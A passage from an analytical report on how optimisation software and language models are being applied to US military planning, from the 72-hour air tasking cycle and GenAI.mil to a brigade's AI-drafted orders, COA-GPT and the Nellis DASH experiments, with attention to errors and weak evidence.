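| Matching and allocation | 48–18 | Master air attack plan | Planners' judgement and direct contact with units | Gather data for matching; calculate the allocation |
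| Order production | 18–12 | Air tasking order and two related documents | TBMCS | Generate the documents and versions for partners |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | Missions flown | Existing control systems | Outside the proposal |
| Assessment | During and after flying | Reports for later cycles | Existing analysis tools | Outside the proposal |

In the first stage, the staff turns the commander's guidance into a directive for one day of air operations. The Air Force's own manual starts the timeline earlier, 108 hours before flying, when strategy teams review longer-term plans. In both versions, the staff finishes the directive 60 hours before flying.

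During target development and nomination, headquarters propose targets, rank them against that directive, and lock the list at 36 hours. They have mostly used Excel and PowerPoint for this stage, so they often end up with conflicting copies here too.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that this can cause deaths. For example, new information may lead a headquarters to move a site from the target list to the no-strike list, which records places that forces must not attack. A planner working from an old copy of either list may miss the change, which could result in harm to civilians or friendly troops.

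The matching and allocation stage takes 30 hours and overlaps with the stages before and after it. To make the work manageable, flying units promise a set number of flights each day, by aircraft type and with a standard load. Planners match these flights to the tasks on the list, and if a task needs something unusual, they work out a solution with the unit. During allocation, they then fit all the missions into one timetable with their tankers, escorts and other supporting aircraft. The result, the master air attack plan, is due about 24 hours before flying begins. The best match is often unavailable for some tasks, so planners have to repeat the process.

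During order production, the staff adds the details that crews need and issues three documents: the air tasking order, special instructions on procedures, and an airspace control order that sets corridors, altitudes and restricted areas. The tasking order and the airspace control order follow rigid, machine-readable formats, while the special instructions also have to be read by people. All three are due 12 hours before flying begins.

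The Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS) is software that automates the drafting of these documents from the master plan. Lockheed Martin developed it in the late 1990s, and the air operations centre for the Middle East first received it in 2000–2001.

TBMCS no longer generates the three documents everywhere, though Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe it as the current system for doing so. Katz and Ising (2021) recount that in November 2020 the Middle East centre told Kessel Run, the Air Force's in-house software organisation, that TBMCS "continues to give us problems". Kessel Run was building a replacement, the Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite (KRADOS). Volpe, in *609th AOC optimizes ATO production, first to use KRADOS operationally*, reports that the centre used it for a master air attack plan in May 2021. KRADOS fully replaced TBMCS there on 20 November 2022, according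 to AFCENT, the Air Force command for the region.

Other centres are further behind. The Air Force has 21 air operations centres, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center* reported in February 2026 that KRADOS had only started to reach them. The Air Force was then planning a further generation that would include AI, and expected to issue a final request for bids in November 2026 and award a contract in June 2027. Defense Daily's *Air Force Mulls Draft Solicitation On Future Air Operations Center Weapon System* later gave January as the date for the final request.

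The 72-hour timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and US joint doctrine kept it in 2018. Even when everything works, three or four days pass between new guidance and the missions that carry it out. One of the two CSET writers saw this delay repeatedly frustrate General Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Centres hold a few aircraft in reserve for urgent tasks. It is harder to meet a commander's request to move several dozen existing tasks forward to the next day, because there are too many for the reserve, it is too late for the normal cycle, and every aircraft that planners reassign leaves a gap elsewhere, as in the cargo example.

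### What CSET proposes and expects

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a single decision-support system for the middle of the cycle. It would hold one current set of data, produce the allocation and print the orders. They say that no such system exists, although parts of it may be in development. They list seven Air Force tools that could be steps towards it, including ARTIV and programs for scheduling crews and reconnaissance. As far as they know, only KRADOS works inside the centres with live data.

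They also leave the detailed matching and mission planning to people, because they think software is unlikely to do this work reliably. For these tasks, software would only gather the information that planners now collect by contacting each unit. They expect the largest change in allocation. A program would produce a timetable in minutes and staff would review and adjust it, so the step might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18.

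Nobody has measured these expected savings. The figure of 12 to 18 hours comes from a 2005 study by three Air Force officers, although the 2024 Air Force manual still has much the same timetable. For target nomination, the two writers extrapolate from an Army corps that used the Maven Smart System to plan artillery fire, which they say is a simpler process.

They also write that software would speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. The three stages last 24, 30 and 6 hours, which add up to 60, but they overlap and together take 48 hours, from 60 to 12 hours before flying. Cutting allocation from between 12 and 18 hours to three would shorten the cycle by at most 9 to 15 hours if nothing else changed. To shorten it further, headquarters would also have to hold their meetings and approvals sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that faster processing rarely helps much unless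 decision roles and human oversight change with it.

Their other case study, also a proposal, concerns supplying ammunition to Army artillery units. Planners forecast how much the units will need, collect reports of what they have, write an order and then arrange transport. The reports are supposed to extend up to 72 hours ahead but have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staff check them by hand and coordinate by voice, email and chat.

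In the proposed version, software would update the forecast whenever the fire plan changed and subtract what units had used. It would keep a draft order ready for the commander to approve, and a routing program with data on road conditions would suggest deliveries. If a bridge closed, planners could have a new delivery plan in minutes and use the time saved to act sooner or examine more options. The Army is already developing better stock reports and route data, but nobody has combined them into the proposed system.

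### How far the comparison with parcel firms holds

Both proposals rely on a comparison with FedEx, UPS and Amazon. These firms keep live records of their parcels, warehouses, vehicles and workers, and their programs assign parcels to vehicles and rearrange the schedule when an urgent parcel comes in. The exact methods are trade secrets, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use academic research, trade articles, company documents and conversations with people who have worked in the business.

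The comparison with FedEx and UPS is about 30 years old. *The DARPA advanced logistics project* made it when describing a programme that DARPA began in 1996. If the methods were known then, something other than mathematics explains why air planners still use spreadsheets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mainly blame the shortage of usable data on friendly forces.

The comparison is fairly accurate for moving supplies behind the front. Trucks and transport aircraft both have limits on load and time, and the formula above fits either. The comparison also shows why software is good at handling late changes. A program can trace a chain of reassignments through thousands of flights, which a team with a spreadsheet cannot do before the deadline.

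Air missions fit the formula less neatly than parcel deliveries, although Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the two problems mathematically the same. A parcel van can usually do its round alone, but a combat aircraft may need a tanker at one place and an escort at another, each within minutes of a set time. If the tanker is late, every mission that depends on it has to change. Planners can add these links to the formula as constraints, but this makes the problem larger and leaves fewer workable answers.

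An adversary changes the problem more deeply than breakdowns or storms do, because it may target the aircraft whose loss would hurt most. In the cargo example, losing C raises fuel use from 64 to 69 tonnes and losing A raises it to 82, but if B is lost, no assignment delivers all three loads. An opponent able to ground one aircraft would choose B, although nothing in the lowest-fuel plan identifies it as critical. Planners therefore need to minimise the harm from the worst disruption an opponent could cause, which usually means paying for spare aircraft that a parcel firm would regard as waste. ARTIV's game-theory feature is an attempt at this, but its usefulness depends on how well the intelligence data describe the opponent. For ground deliveries, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves note that UPS does not drive off-road or through contested territory.

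Errors in the data can also go unnoticed until a plan changes. Suppose the field hospital weighs 19 tonnes, not the 16 on the list. The original schedule still works, because aircraft A can lift 20. When A breaks down, the program moves the hospital to B, which can lift only 18, and the ground crew discovers the mistake at the aircraft. A parcel firm can weigh and scan each item as it enters the network, but a military planner may have to schedule equipment that a distant unit has not yet packed.

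Parcel firms also have the fairly stable aims of delivering on time and keeping costs down. A commander's aims can change while the schedule is in use, sometimes because of what the previous day's missions achieved. In the revised cargo plan, B flies both the hospital and the water plant. The fuel total is the same whichever goes first, so the formula ranks both orders equally. If people in the camp have started to fall ill from dirty water, the order matters more than anything else in the plan, and somebody has to notice and change the program's instructions.

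## Language models that read orders and draft plans

Most of what a planning team reads and writes is prose, which large language models can work on directly, while scheduling programs work on numbers. Staffs mainly use the models to search long documents and write first drafts, and people still decide what the plan should be.

### From the source order to a draft

Suppose the higher headquarters' order for the earthquake runs to 200 pages, and a planner wants every task, limit and deadline in it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the order fits, the software can give the model the whole file. For larger collections, such as an order plus several manuals, many tools use retrieval-augmented generation. The software cuts the files into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the planner's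 question the same way, picks the passages with the most similar numbers and passes them to the model, which writes an answer from them. A well-designed tool also cites the source paragraph number for each item.

The model can use only the passages that the search supplies. If 12 passages contain deadlines and the search supplies only 10, at least two deadlines will be missing from the answer, however good the model is. The search is most likely to miss constraints that appear in unexpected places. For example, a sentence in the medical annex might bar patients with head injuries from unpressurised aircraft. This restricts the air plan, but a search for "restrictions on flights" may rank the sentence too low to include it.

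The model then sorts what it has into explicit tasks, implied tasks, limits and deadlines, and puts each item in its place in the order. Army orders always have the same five paragraphs, so this step suits a model well. Planners can check some of the results against a source text in seconds, but for others there is no text to check against:

| What the model writes | How a planner can check it |
|---|---|
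| "Evacuate all civilians by day 10", with a paragraph number | Open the paragraph and compare the wording |
| A list of every explicit task | Read the whole order, because references do not reveal an omission |
| A task the order only implies, such as checking identities | Judge whether the mission requires it |
| A flight or driving time | Calculate it again from the route and speed |
| An order paragraph based on what a planner said aloud | Compare it with the recording, or ask the planner |
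| An assumption, such as that the runway will last | Ask the engineers, then keep watching the runway |

The references a language model provides help only if someone opens the sources. In Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*, Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, who uses these tools to write Army manuals, says that the most common invention is a nonexistent source, such as a 1994 journal article by a "Colonel Jones". A reader who looks for that article will soon find the mistake, but it takes longer to notice that a real source does not support the claim it is cited for.

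### Mission analysis at an Army staff college

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes in detail how two students at the Army's Command and General Staff College built such a system. A group of 14 other students carried out mission analysis in the usual way, with very little AI. The two students did the same job with AI agents they set up on Vantage, a data platform made by Palantir.

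They divided the work among four agents. The first read all the scenario documents, the relevant manuals and the commander's guidance, and listed tasks, limits, assumptions, shortages and risks. The second, an intelligence agent, received only the main order, the intelligence annex and its own manuals, and described the terrain and the enemy. The third combined these results into a timeline, a mission statement and criteria for comparing courses of action. The fourth made the briefing slides from the other agents' work, without access to the original documents. This saved effort, but if the first agent had misread a deadline, the fourth could not have caught the mistake and would have copied it onto a slide.

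The two students finished in two hours, including one spent setting up the agents. The 14 students took about five hours, although the times listed for their separate tasks add up to five and a half. The pair therefore used 4 person-hours, compared with roughly 70 for the larger group.

The AI briefing was less complete than the human one. Weist and Kepley rated it 60 per cent equivalent, or 90 per cent excluding the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. The intelligence section scored 30 per cent because the agent could describe an obstacle map but could not draw one. Risk assessments were missing because the students' instructions to the agents had gaps.

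This was a single run, so another group or scenario might have given quite different numbers. The equivalence score is also hard to interpret because it measures how closely the agents' work matched the students', and the students may have been wrong. Weist and Kepley thought the agents wrote clearer mission statements than the students, but on a strict reading of the scale an improvement counts as a mismatch. The agents also ran on models comparable to GPT-4.1, which came out in 2025 and is now well behind the best available.

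### GenAI.mil and ChatGPT Mil

Most US military staff can now use a stronger general-purpose model without building one. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a web portal for its three million service members, civilians and contractors, which initially offered Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, and Grok for Government. An official who spoke to Nextgov for *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) preferred Gemini for searching sources and ChatGPT for working on text.

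Anthropic's Claude was also due to join the Pentagon's generative AI portal, but a dispute over terms of use prevented it. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the contract to bar Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge ruled that designation illegal.

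The number of GenAI.mil users has grown quickly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May 2026 that the portal had more than 1.2 million users (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). By June it had 1.5 million, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said it had 1.7 million, with about 500,000 using generative AI almost every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026).

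A day later, Graham (2026) published *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The weekly number cannot exceed the total if both count the same people. Mazol may have used an old figure for the total, since the Pentagon had already reported 1.7 million in August.

These totals don't show how many people use the portal to plan operations, because they count someone who fills in a travel form the same as someone who drafts a campaign order. In May, Stanley reported that the Pentagon had formally trained just over 30,000 people, or about one user in 40.

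The best-known planning example is from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used GenAI.mil to write an exercise order for US Southern Command's region, Latin America and the Caribbean. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), citing congressional testimony, reports that nine writers finished the order in six weeks, while a much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months. An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* said the job was to write both corps and division orders, which usually takes nine to 12 months.

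The corps worked between four and nine times as fast as usual, depending on which baseline is right. This saved 77 to 88 per cent of the time, far more than the 36 per cent reported for Thunderforge, a planning project for combatant commands. Both baselines are officials' estimates of normal practice. Nobody has published a comparison of the orders' quality or of how much the nine writers had to correct.

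The type of information allowed on the portal also restricts its use in planning. GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, including "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. An OpenAI official suggested disaster-response planning and drafting transport requirements as possible uses, and both would help the earthquake team. But Navy guidance forbids entering personal or health information, so a Navy planner could not upload the list of injured evacuees. War plans are mostly secret, but Mazol said the Pentagon would put these models on its secret and top-secret networks too. Military Times reports that the Pentagon is also developing separate AI tools for combat operations.

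A model can produce a sensitive answer even from unclassified files. Garrett Lee, who sells security products for Broadcom, gave an example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An organisation gives a model maintenance schedules, stock levels and deployment dates, each properly protected, and asks which units will be least ready over the next 60 days. The answer identifies weaknesses that no single file contained. Planners routinely ask questions like this for their running estimates.

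### Paperwork in cyber protection teams

Cyber protection teams defend military networks, and their planning is largely document work. Senior Airman Aaron Quiroga of the Air Force estimates that planning a mission can take three to four months. Leonard (2026) reports in *DAF-MIT AI Accelerator Phantom projects show human expertise remains central* that about 75 per cent of the work is analysing requirements, writing reports and giving briefings.

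Quiroga is building a tool that retrieves passages from a team's documents and drafts plans and reports from them. The user edits the text directly and accepts or rejects each change the software suggests. This makes the user less likely to miss a new sentence in a plan, although someone facing a hundred suggestions may start to accept them without reading them.

Quiroga expects large savings but has not yet measured any. If the tool halved the document work and nothing else changed, a four-month planning period would shrink to two and a half months. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's generative AI task force, has reported a bigger gain from an agent that his own team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. He said it cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

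### A brigade's orders at Fort Polk

Another part of the 101st Airborne, its 3rd Brigade, has given the fullest account of using language models under time pressure. The brigade used them at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where brigades fight a resident opposing force. Three captains on its staff described the experience in *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A brigade is a tactical headquarters, well below a combatant command.

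The staff began using AI as soon as an order arrived from the division. A tool listed the explicit and implied tasks, the limits, the command relationships and the deadlines, and officers checked the list. The brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, later told reporters it had taken under half an hour, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026).

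For mission analysis, a separate tool turned the documents into a structured draft that the operations officer could take into the briefing instead of a folder of marked-up notes. Officers still had to confirm the essential tasks, choose the assumptions and assess the risks.

Lajeunesse and colleagues think the most important use was turning speech into an order. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through a complex defence for 20 minutes. The intelligence and fire support officers added details from their own fields while software transcribed everything. Thirty minutes later, the staff had a first draft of the brigade order in the correct format.

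Normally someone takes notes on a planning discussion, interprets them and writes them up, and the commander's meaning can change at each stage. When a language model drafts from a transcript, the staff can compare the draft with what the planners said and question the planners, who are in the room. But a transcript does not record gestures, so if an officer points at the map and says "this ridge", the draft may name the wrong ridge or leave it vague.

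After the staff settled on a concept, AI tools also drafted timelines, order paragraphs and synchronisation matrices. They were particularly useful for late changes, such as the one that required 25 corrections to the evacuation plan.

The brigade's executive officer instead asked a tool for awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery schedule if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early, and took them to the staff's synchronisation meeting. A bad question wastes only a minute or two, so this use carries less risk than having a model write orders, where a mistake can send a unit to the wrong place.

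The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. Lajeunesse and colleagues say this kept to the one-third/two-thirds rule, so at least 69 hours were available for each. Talking through and drafting the spoken plan took only 50 minutes, and the first draft was ready just before the thirteenth hour. If that order took the usual 23 hours, the staff spent about ten more hours on it after the machine drafted it.

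### Errors in the drafts

The drafts contained several kinds of error:

- Wrong unit designations. An order that names the wrong battalion gives one unit a task it cannot do and leaves the right unit without one.
- Inverted phase lines. A phase line is a line on the map that commanders use to coordinate movement, so two units working from different versions may each misjudge where the other is.
- Invented names for control measures, the general term for the lines, points and areas that coordinate units on a map. The names sounded plausible but did not appear in the original order.
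- Travel times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. An hour's error can make one unit miss a meeting with another, or put it in an area that friendly artillery is about to fire on.

A planner can catch a wrong unit or an invented name by searching the original order, and can check a phase line against the map. Travel times are harder to check because 90 minutes looks as reasonable as 150, so someone has to recalculate them from the route and speed. A staff could avoid this by calculating travel times with a route-planning program and using the language model only to put the results into the text.

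The section chiefs caught these errors because they did not assume the output had already been checked. Lajeunesse and colleagues do not say how many errors the chiefs found, and they describe only errors that somebody noticed. They advise other brigades to keep a single master version of each product, track changes to it and name the person who must validate it. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these rules is worse off than one that does not adopt it.

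The evidence for the time savings is also limited. The three captains assessed their own staff's work, and no comparable brigade did the same exercise without the tools. They say their pace was well above that of most brigades but give no figures for the others. Bell said that the battalions had their orders and defences ready 72 hours early, and that the defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempted breach with robots. The brigade was also using drones to find and strike the enemy faster, and Bell attributed part of its tempo to the drones.

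Conditions were also easier than in war. The tools ran on an unclassified network with a working connection that no enemy was trying to cut. A staff that relies on a commercial service over the internet could lose access when it has to write an order. Lajeunesse and colleagues therefore want staffs to rehearse planning without the tools and the Army to have models that run on its own equipment near the front.

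### Why people wrote the courses of action

The brigade did not use the models to develop courses of action. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer stood at the map and worked out each concept themselves. The brigade also did not let AI determine the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorise fire, accept risk or sign orders.

Bell gave a practical reason, telling reporters that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". A plan for a defence depends on which hill overlooks which road, and a text description leaves much of that out. If this is the only reason, better models or a connection to good terrain data could remove it. Bell said AI could still help test courses of action before a fight.

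Lajeunesse and colleagues argue mainly from principle. They say the exclusion is correct under Army doctrine, which makes the commander responsible for framing the problem and accepting risk, and the staff responsible for supporting work. But they also say that developing an option takes imagination, a feel for terrain and an understanding of the enemy. This second argument depends partly on what software is able to do, so better software could weaken it.

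The argument from responsibility is strongest against letting a model approve plans. A commander has to answer for choosing an operation that fails, and a model cannot. The argument is weaker against letting a model suggest options, because staff officers already suggest options that the commander may reject, and the commander remains responsible for the choice whether an option came from an officer or a model.

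In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) draws on the war theorist Carl von Clausewitz to warn more broadly that opponents react in ways no one can predict, reports from the field are often wrong, and numbers leave out courage and the will to fight. In Vietnam, US units exaggerated enemy deaths because their superiors treated the count as a measure of progress. These are good reasons to distrust any confident forecast of a battle, but human planners face the same uncertainty. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, therefore wants commanders to use AI together with human judgement.

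The rotation does not show how well a model would have done at proposing a course of action, because the plans officer never asked one to. The officer built the defence with the commander and could then explain it aloud for 20 minutes, which is an example of planners coming to understand a plan by making it. If a model had proposed the defence, the officer might have found it harder to notice errors in how the draft order described it.

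## Machine-generated courses of action

Other parts of the US military, and researchers in several countries, have tested software that proposes courses of action itself, rather than writing up a defence that people had worked out, as at Fort Polk. A planner gives it the mission, the terrain, the friendly and enemy forces and their positions, and often some doctrine. The software produces several candidate plans, and many systems then simulate and score each one. The planner picks a candidate and types or draws a correction, and the software revises the plan.

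An optimisation program like the one in the cargo example can produce the candidates. So can a reinforcement learning program, which runs the same simulated battle thousands of times and gradually favours the moves that earn a high score. A language model can also write candidates, but the way it generates text does not guarantee that a tank has enough fuel to reach its assigned destination.

Designers therefore often add checks to the language model. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Zhengzhou University in China that divides planning among several AI agents. One explores routes, another assesses the situation and a third assigns actions to each ship, aircraft or vehicle. A validator then rejects plans that break hard limits such as weapon range or ammunition. In a simulator, this system raised mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut the cost of the operation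 by 41.7 per cent compared with asking one model for the whole plan in a single step.

### Deep Green, DARPA's earlier attempt

DARPA tried to build a tool to give commanders options long before language models could write plans. USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008) describes Deep Green, a programme managed by Colonel John Surdu. Its software was meant to help a commander think ahead, notice when a plan was going wrong, and prepare alternatives before anyone needed them. The University of Southern California's share of the work was worth $5.9 million.

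Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid* describes the main parts. A commander would draw on a map while talking, and a tool called Sketch to Plan would turn the drawing and speech into a brigade-level course of action. Blitzkrieg, a fast simulator, would then generate a wide range of possible outcomes, including some the staff had not expected. Crystal Ball would take in the options and control the simulator, and Sketch to Decide would let the commander explore "what if" questions. People would still supply the basic idea of each option.

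It is unclear why DARPA ended Deep Green, because the two accounts date from its early years and describe its aims. The story sometimes told about excessive promises in DARPA's AI projects is about the Strategic Computing Program of the 1980s, not Deep Green. According to a history in War on the Rocks, that programme spent more than $1 billion, delivered less than it had promised and faded away in the early 1990s.

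Deep Green could simulate only a small share of the ways an operation might unfold, and newer systems have the same limit. If each side has three choices at each of ten decision points, the operation can unfold in 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways. Someone therefore has to decide which enemy choices are worth considering.

### COA-GPT, from StarCraft to Fort Irwin

The Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT uses a language model to write courses of action. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested it on an attack across a river. The 16 friendly units, mostly tanks, had to cross, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, received the mission, the coordinates of four bridges, and the type and position of every unit. It also received a few sentences of doctrine listing forms of manoeuvre and the main offensive and defensive tasks. Another version also received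 a satellite image with the forces marked on it.

For each option, the model wrote a name, a short description of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit. The only two commands available were to move to a point, fighting anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The model also had to explain why the option passed the usual tests for a course of action, but this was not an independent check because the same model had written the plan.

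Planners saw each option as a sketch with a summary and could type corrections. To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two corrections every time. The first assigned friendly aviation units to attack enemy aviation units. The second sent only the scout to one bridge and split the remaining ground forces into two groups, which would advance on the enemy artillery. The second correction supplied a good part of a plan, so any improvement it brought was partly a person's work.

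The simulation was a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. A plan gained ten points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat across a bridge. A tank that crossed, destroyed one enemy and was then destroyed added a net ten points. The published rules gave no points for seizing the objective, although the mission required it.

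Even without corrections, the text-only version scored better on average than earlier programs trained by reinforcement learning, one of which needed 112,000 simulated battles. With corrections, the best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit a single command at the start, while the expert and the older programs could adjust throughout the battle. The expert's score therefore reflects skill in controlling units during the battle as well as planning, and it does not show whose plan was better.

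The sample was also effectively smaller than 50 runs per version, because each version's runs came from only five plans, each simulated ten times in a game where chance plays little part. The enemy took up fixed positions at the crossings, and its aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. Goecks and Waytowich left testing against an enemy that adapts to the plan for future work.

In July 2026 the laboratory took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California. DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes COA-GPT as a research testbed with components that researchers can swap. Leaders at several headquarters can now direct its AI agents by drawing on a shared map, much as Deep Green's designers intended. Amar Marathe, who manages the project, says one of the major scientific hurdles is conveying intent to machines across a dispersed team.

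DVIDS repeats the aim of cutting planning time from days or hours to seconds but gives no measured times or plan scores from Fort Irwin. The StarCraft trial used a model that is now well out of date, but it still provides more evidence of how good the plans are. The laboratory next wants to study how such tools change the work of a planning staff and which skills planners will need.

In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's commercial AIP platform for tactical planning at the battalion level and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misread data, gave inconsistent answers and handled graphics poorly.

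### The Nellis sprints

The most quoted comparison between people and software comes from air battle management rather than campaign planning. In 2025 the Air Force worked with a battle lab at Nellis Air Force Base in Las Vegas to run three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each focused on one part of the job, and developers had about two weeks to build their tools.

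In DASH 2, the tools matched weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude said they produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The software was therefore about 400 times as fast per option. However, some of its options would not have worked, and the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

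Henley (2025) gives a more upbeat official account in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of those were valid, 90 of the 300 would be faulty, and an officer checking all 300 at one minute each would need five hours to find them.

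The figures people usually cite come from DASH 3, in September 2025. Six companies and one military software team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software generated courses of action in under a minute, and that the best results were 97 per cent "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

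The two percentages are hard to interpret because the Air Force's account leaves out most of the method, including the number of operators and options, who rated the options, whether the raters knew which ones came from software, and how they defined "viable". An article in War on the Rocks describes a viable plan as one that could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces. Without the sample size, readers cannot tell whether 97 per cent means 29 options out of 30 or 970 out of 1,000. The account also compares the best tool with people in general. A fairer comparison would use the average of all the tools or the best human team.

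Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, qualified its results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the 97 per cent result had cleaned its data beforehand by standardising figures, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written material for its software. The operators had about 20 pages to read, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress with problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship and investigating an unusual electromagnetic signal. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

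Ohlund said people often forgot or misremembered the new information, while the best tools retained all of it. So DASH 3 is good evidence that software can apply many unfamiliar limits consistently once someone has prepared the data. It does not show that an experienced staff working on a familiar problem would get half its options wrong.

The experiment may also have missed weather-related mistakes, because the organisers could not fully simulate weather and people announced effects such as closed airfields manually. The one error that Claude had described after DASH 2 involved the weather. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (invented facts), but an option can contain only true facts and still use the wrong sensor. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some outputs as about 80 per cent of a solution and a good starting point.

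None of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps toward an executable plan in the Air Force's battle management framework.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three of those steps in a two-week follow-up called MASH. One tool suggested what could be done about a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces and timing. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that six companies and a military team again supplied the software. Space Force personnel joined the Air Force operators. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the companies' tools, which was probably the main technical advance over the earlier sprints.

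Captain Adam Sochia said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but could finish five or six in that time with the tool. Some of this gain may have come from a week's practice. Henley also reports that the number and quality of courses of action rose in the second week, after developers acted on the operators' comments, but gives no figures.

In July, Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends matched the previous sprints (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). A viability figure for MASH would be especially useful because errors add up across linked tools, as they did across the evacuation files. If three tools were each independently right 90 per cent of the time, all three would be right together only 73 per cent of the time.

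### What a simulation adds and assumes

A simulation can test an option against more enemy replies than officers around a map have time to discuss. It can also track fuel, losses and timing for each reply. The result depends heavily on how the simulation selects the enemy's replies.

Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, used 50 invented scenarios to measure how the success of friendly (Blue) plans depends on how hard the enemy (Red) searches for a reply. Blue won 92 per cent of the battles when Red used the first reply it generated, and 82 per cent when Red generated eight replies and used the best. The Blue plans were the same in both cases, so the higher figure partly reflected Red's limited search. The policies tested chose largely at random and did not use a language model, and Vidra and colleagues warn that their scores may reward plans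 that experts would reject.

They also found that a setting in their software meant to change how a scenario was framed was stored only as a label, so the program generated the same plans regardless. A test of whether framing mattered therefore showed exactly zero effect. A staff using a similar tool could easily have taken this as proof that its plan was robust.

Huang and colleagues argue that a scripted enemy can make testing a plan too easy. They built an opponent that predicts where the attacker's most important platforms will go and moves its defences and firepower accordingly. It raised the average suppression rate, their measure of how well the defence held back the attack, by 31.8 per cent compared with a rule-based opponent. This makes the test stricter, but a tougher opponent does not necessarily behave more like a real enemy commander. The attacker also had to follow its plan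 exactly, whereas real units would adapt.

Even a simple combat model shows how much depends on assumptions about the enemy. Vidra and colleagues used one in the style of Frederick Lanchester's equations from the First World War. In the basic version, Blue has *B* units and Red has *R*. Each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many opponents are still shooting:

d*B*/d*t* = −*rR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*

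Here *b* and *r* are the numbers of opponents that one Blue or Red unit destroys per hour. It follows that *bB*² − *rR*² stays constant throughout the battle, so Blue wins if *bB*² is larger than *rR*² at the start. Suppose 100 Blue units fight 80 equally effective Red ones. Blue wins with 60 left, because 100² − 80² = 60². If each Red unit is 60 per cent more effective, Red's figure rises from 6,400 to 10,240, more than Blue's 10,000, and Red wins with about 12 units left. If the staff had underestimated Red's weapons and assumed the two sides were equally effective, the model would have predicted a comfortable Blue victory.

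Gallitelli cites South African operations researchers who seriously doubt that Lanchester's theories apply to real battles, even though war games often use them. A simulation can still show that an option fails under assumptions favourable to it, which is a good reason to drop or fix the option. Success in a simulation is weaker evidence, because it may depend on a wrong assumption.

### How one weight can reverse a ranking

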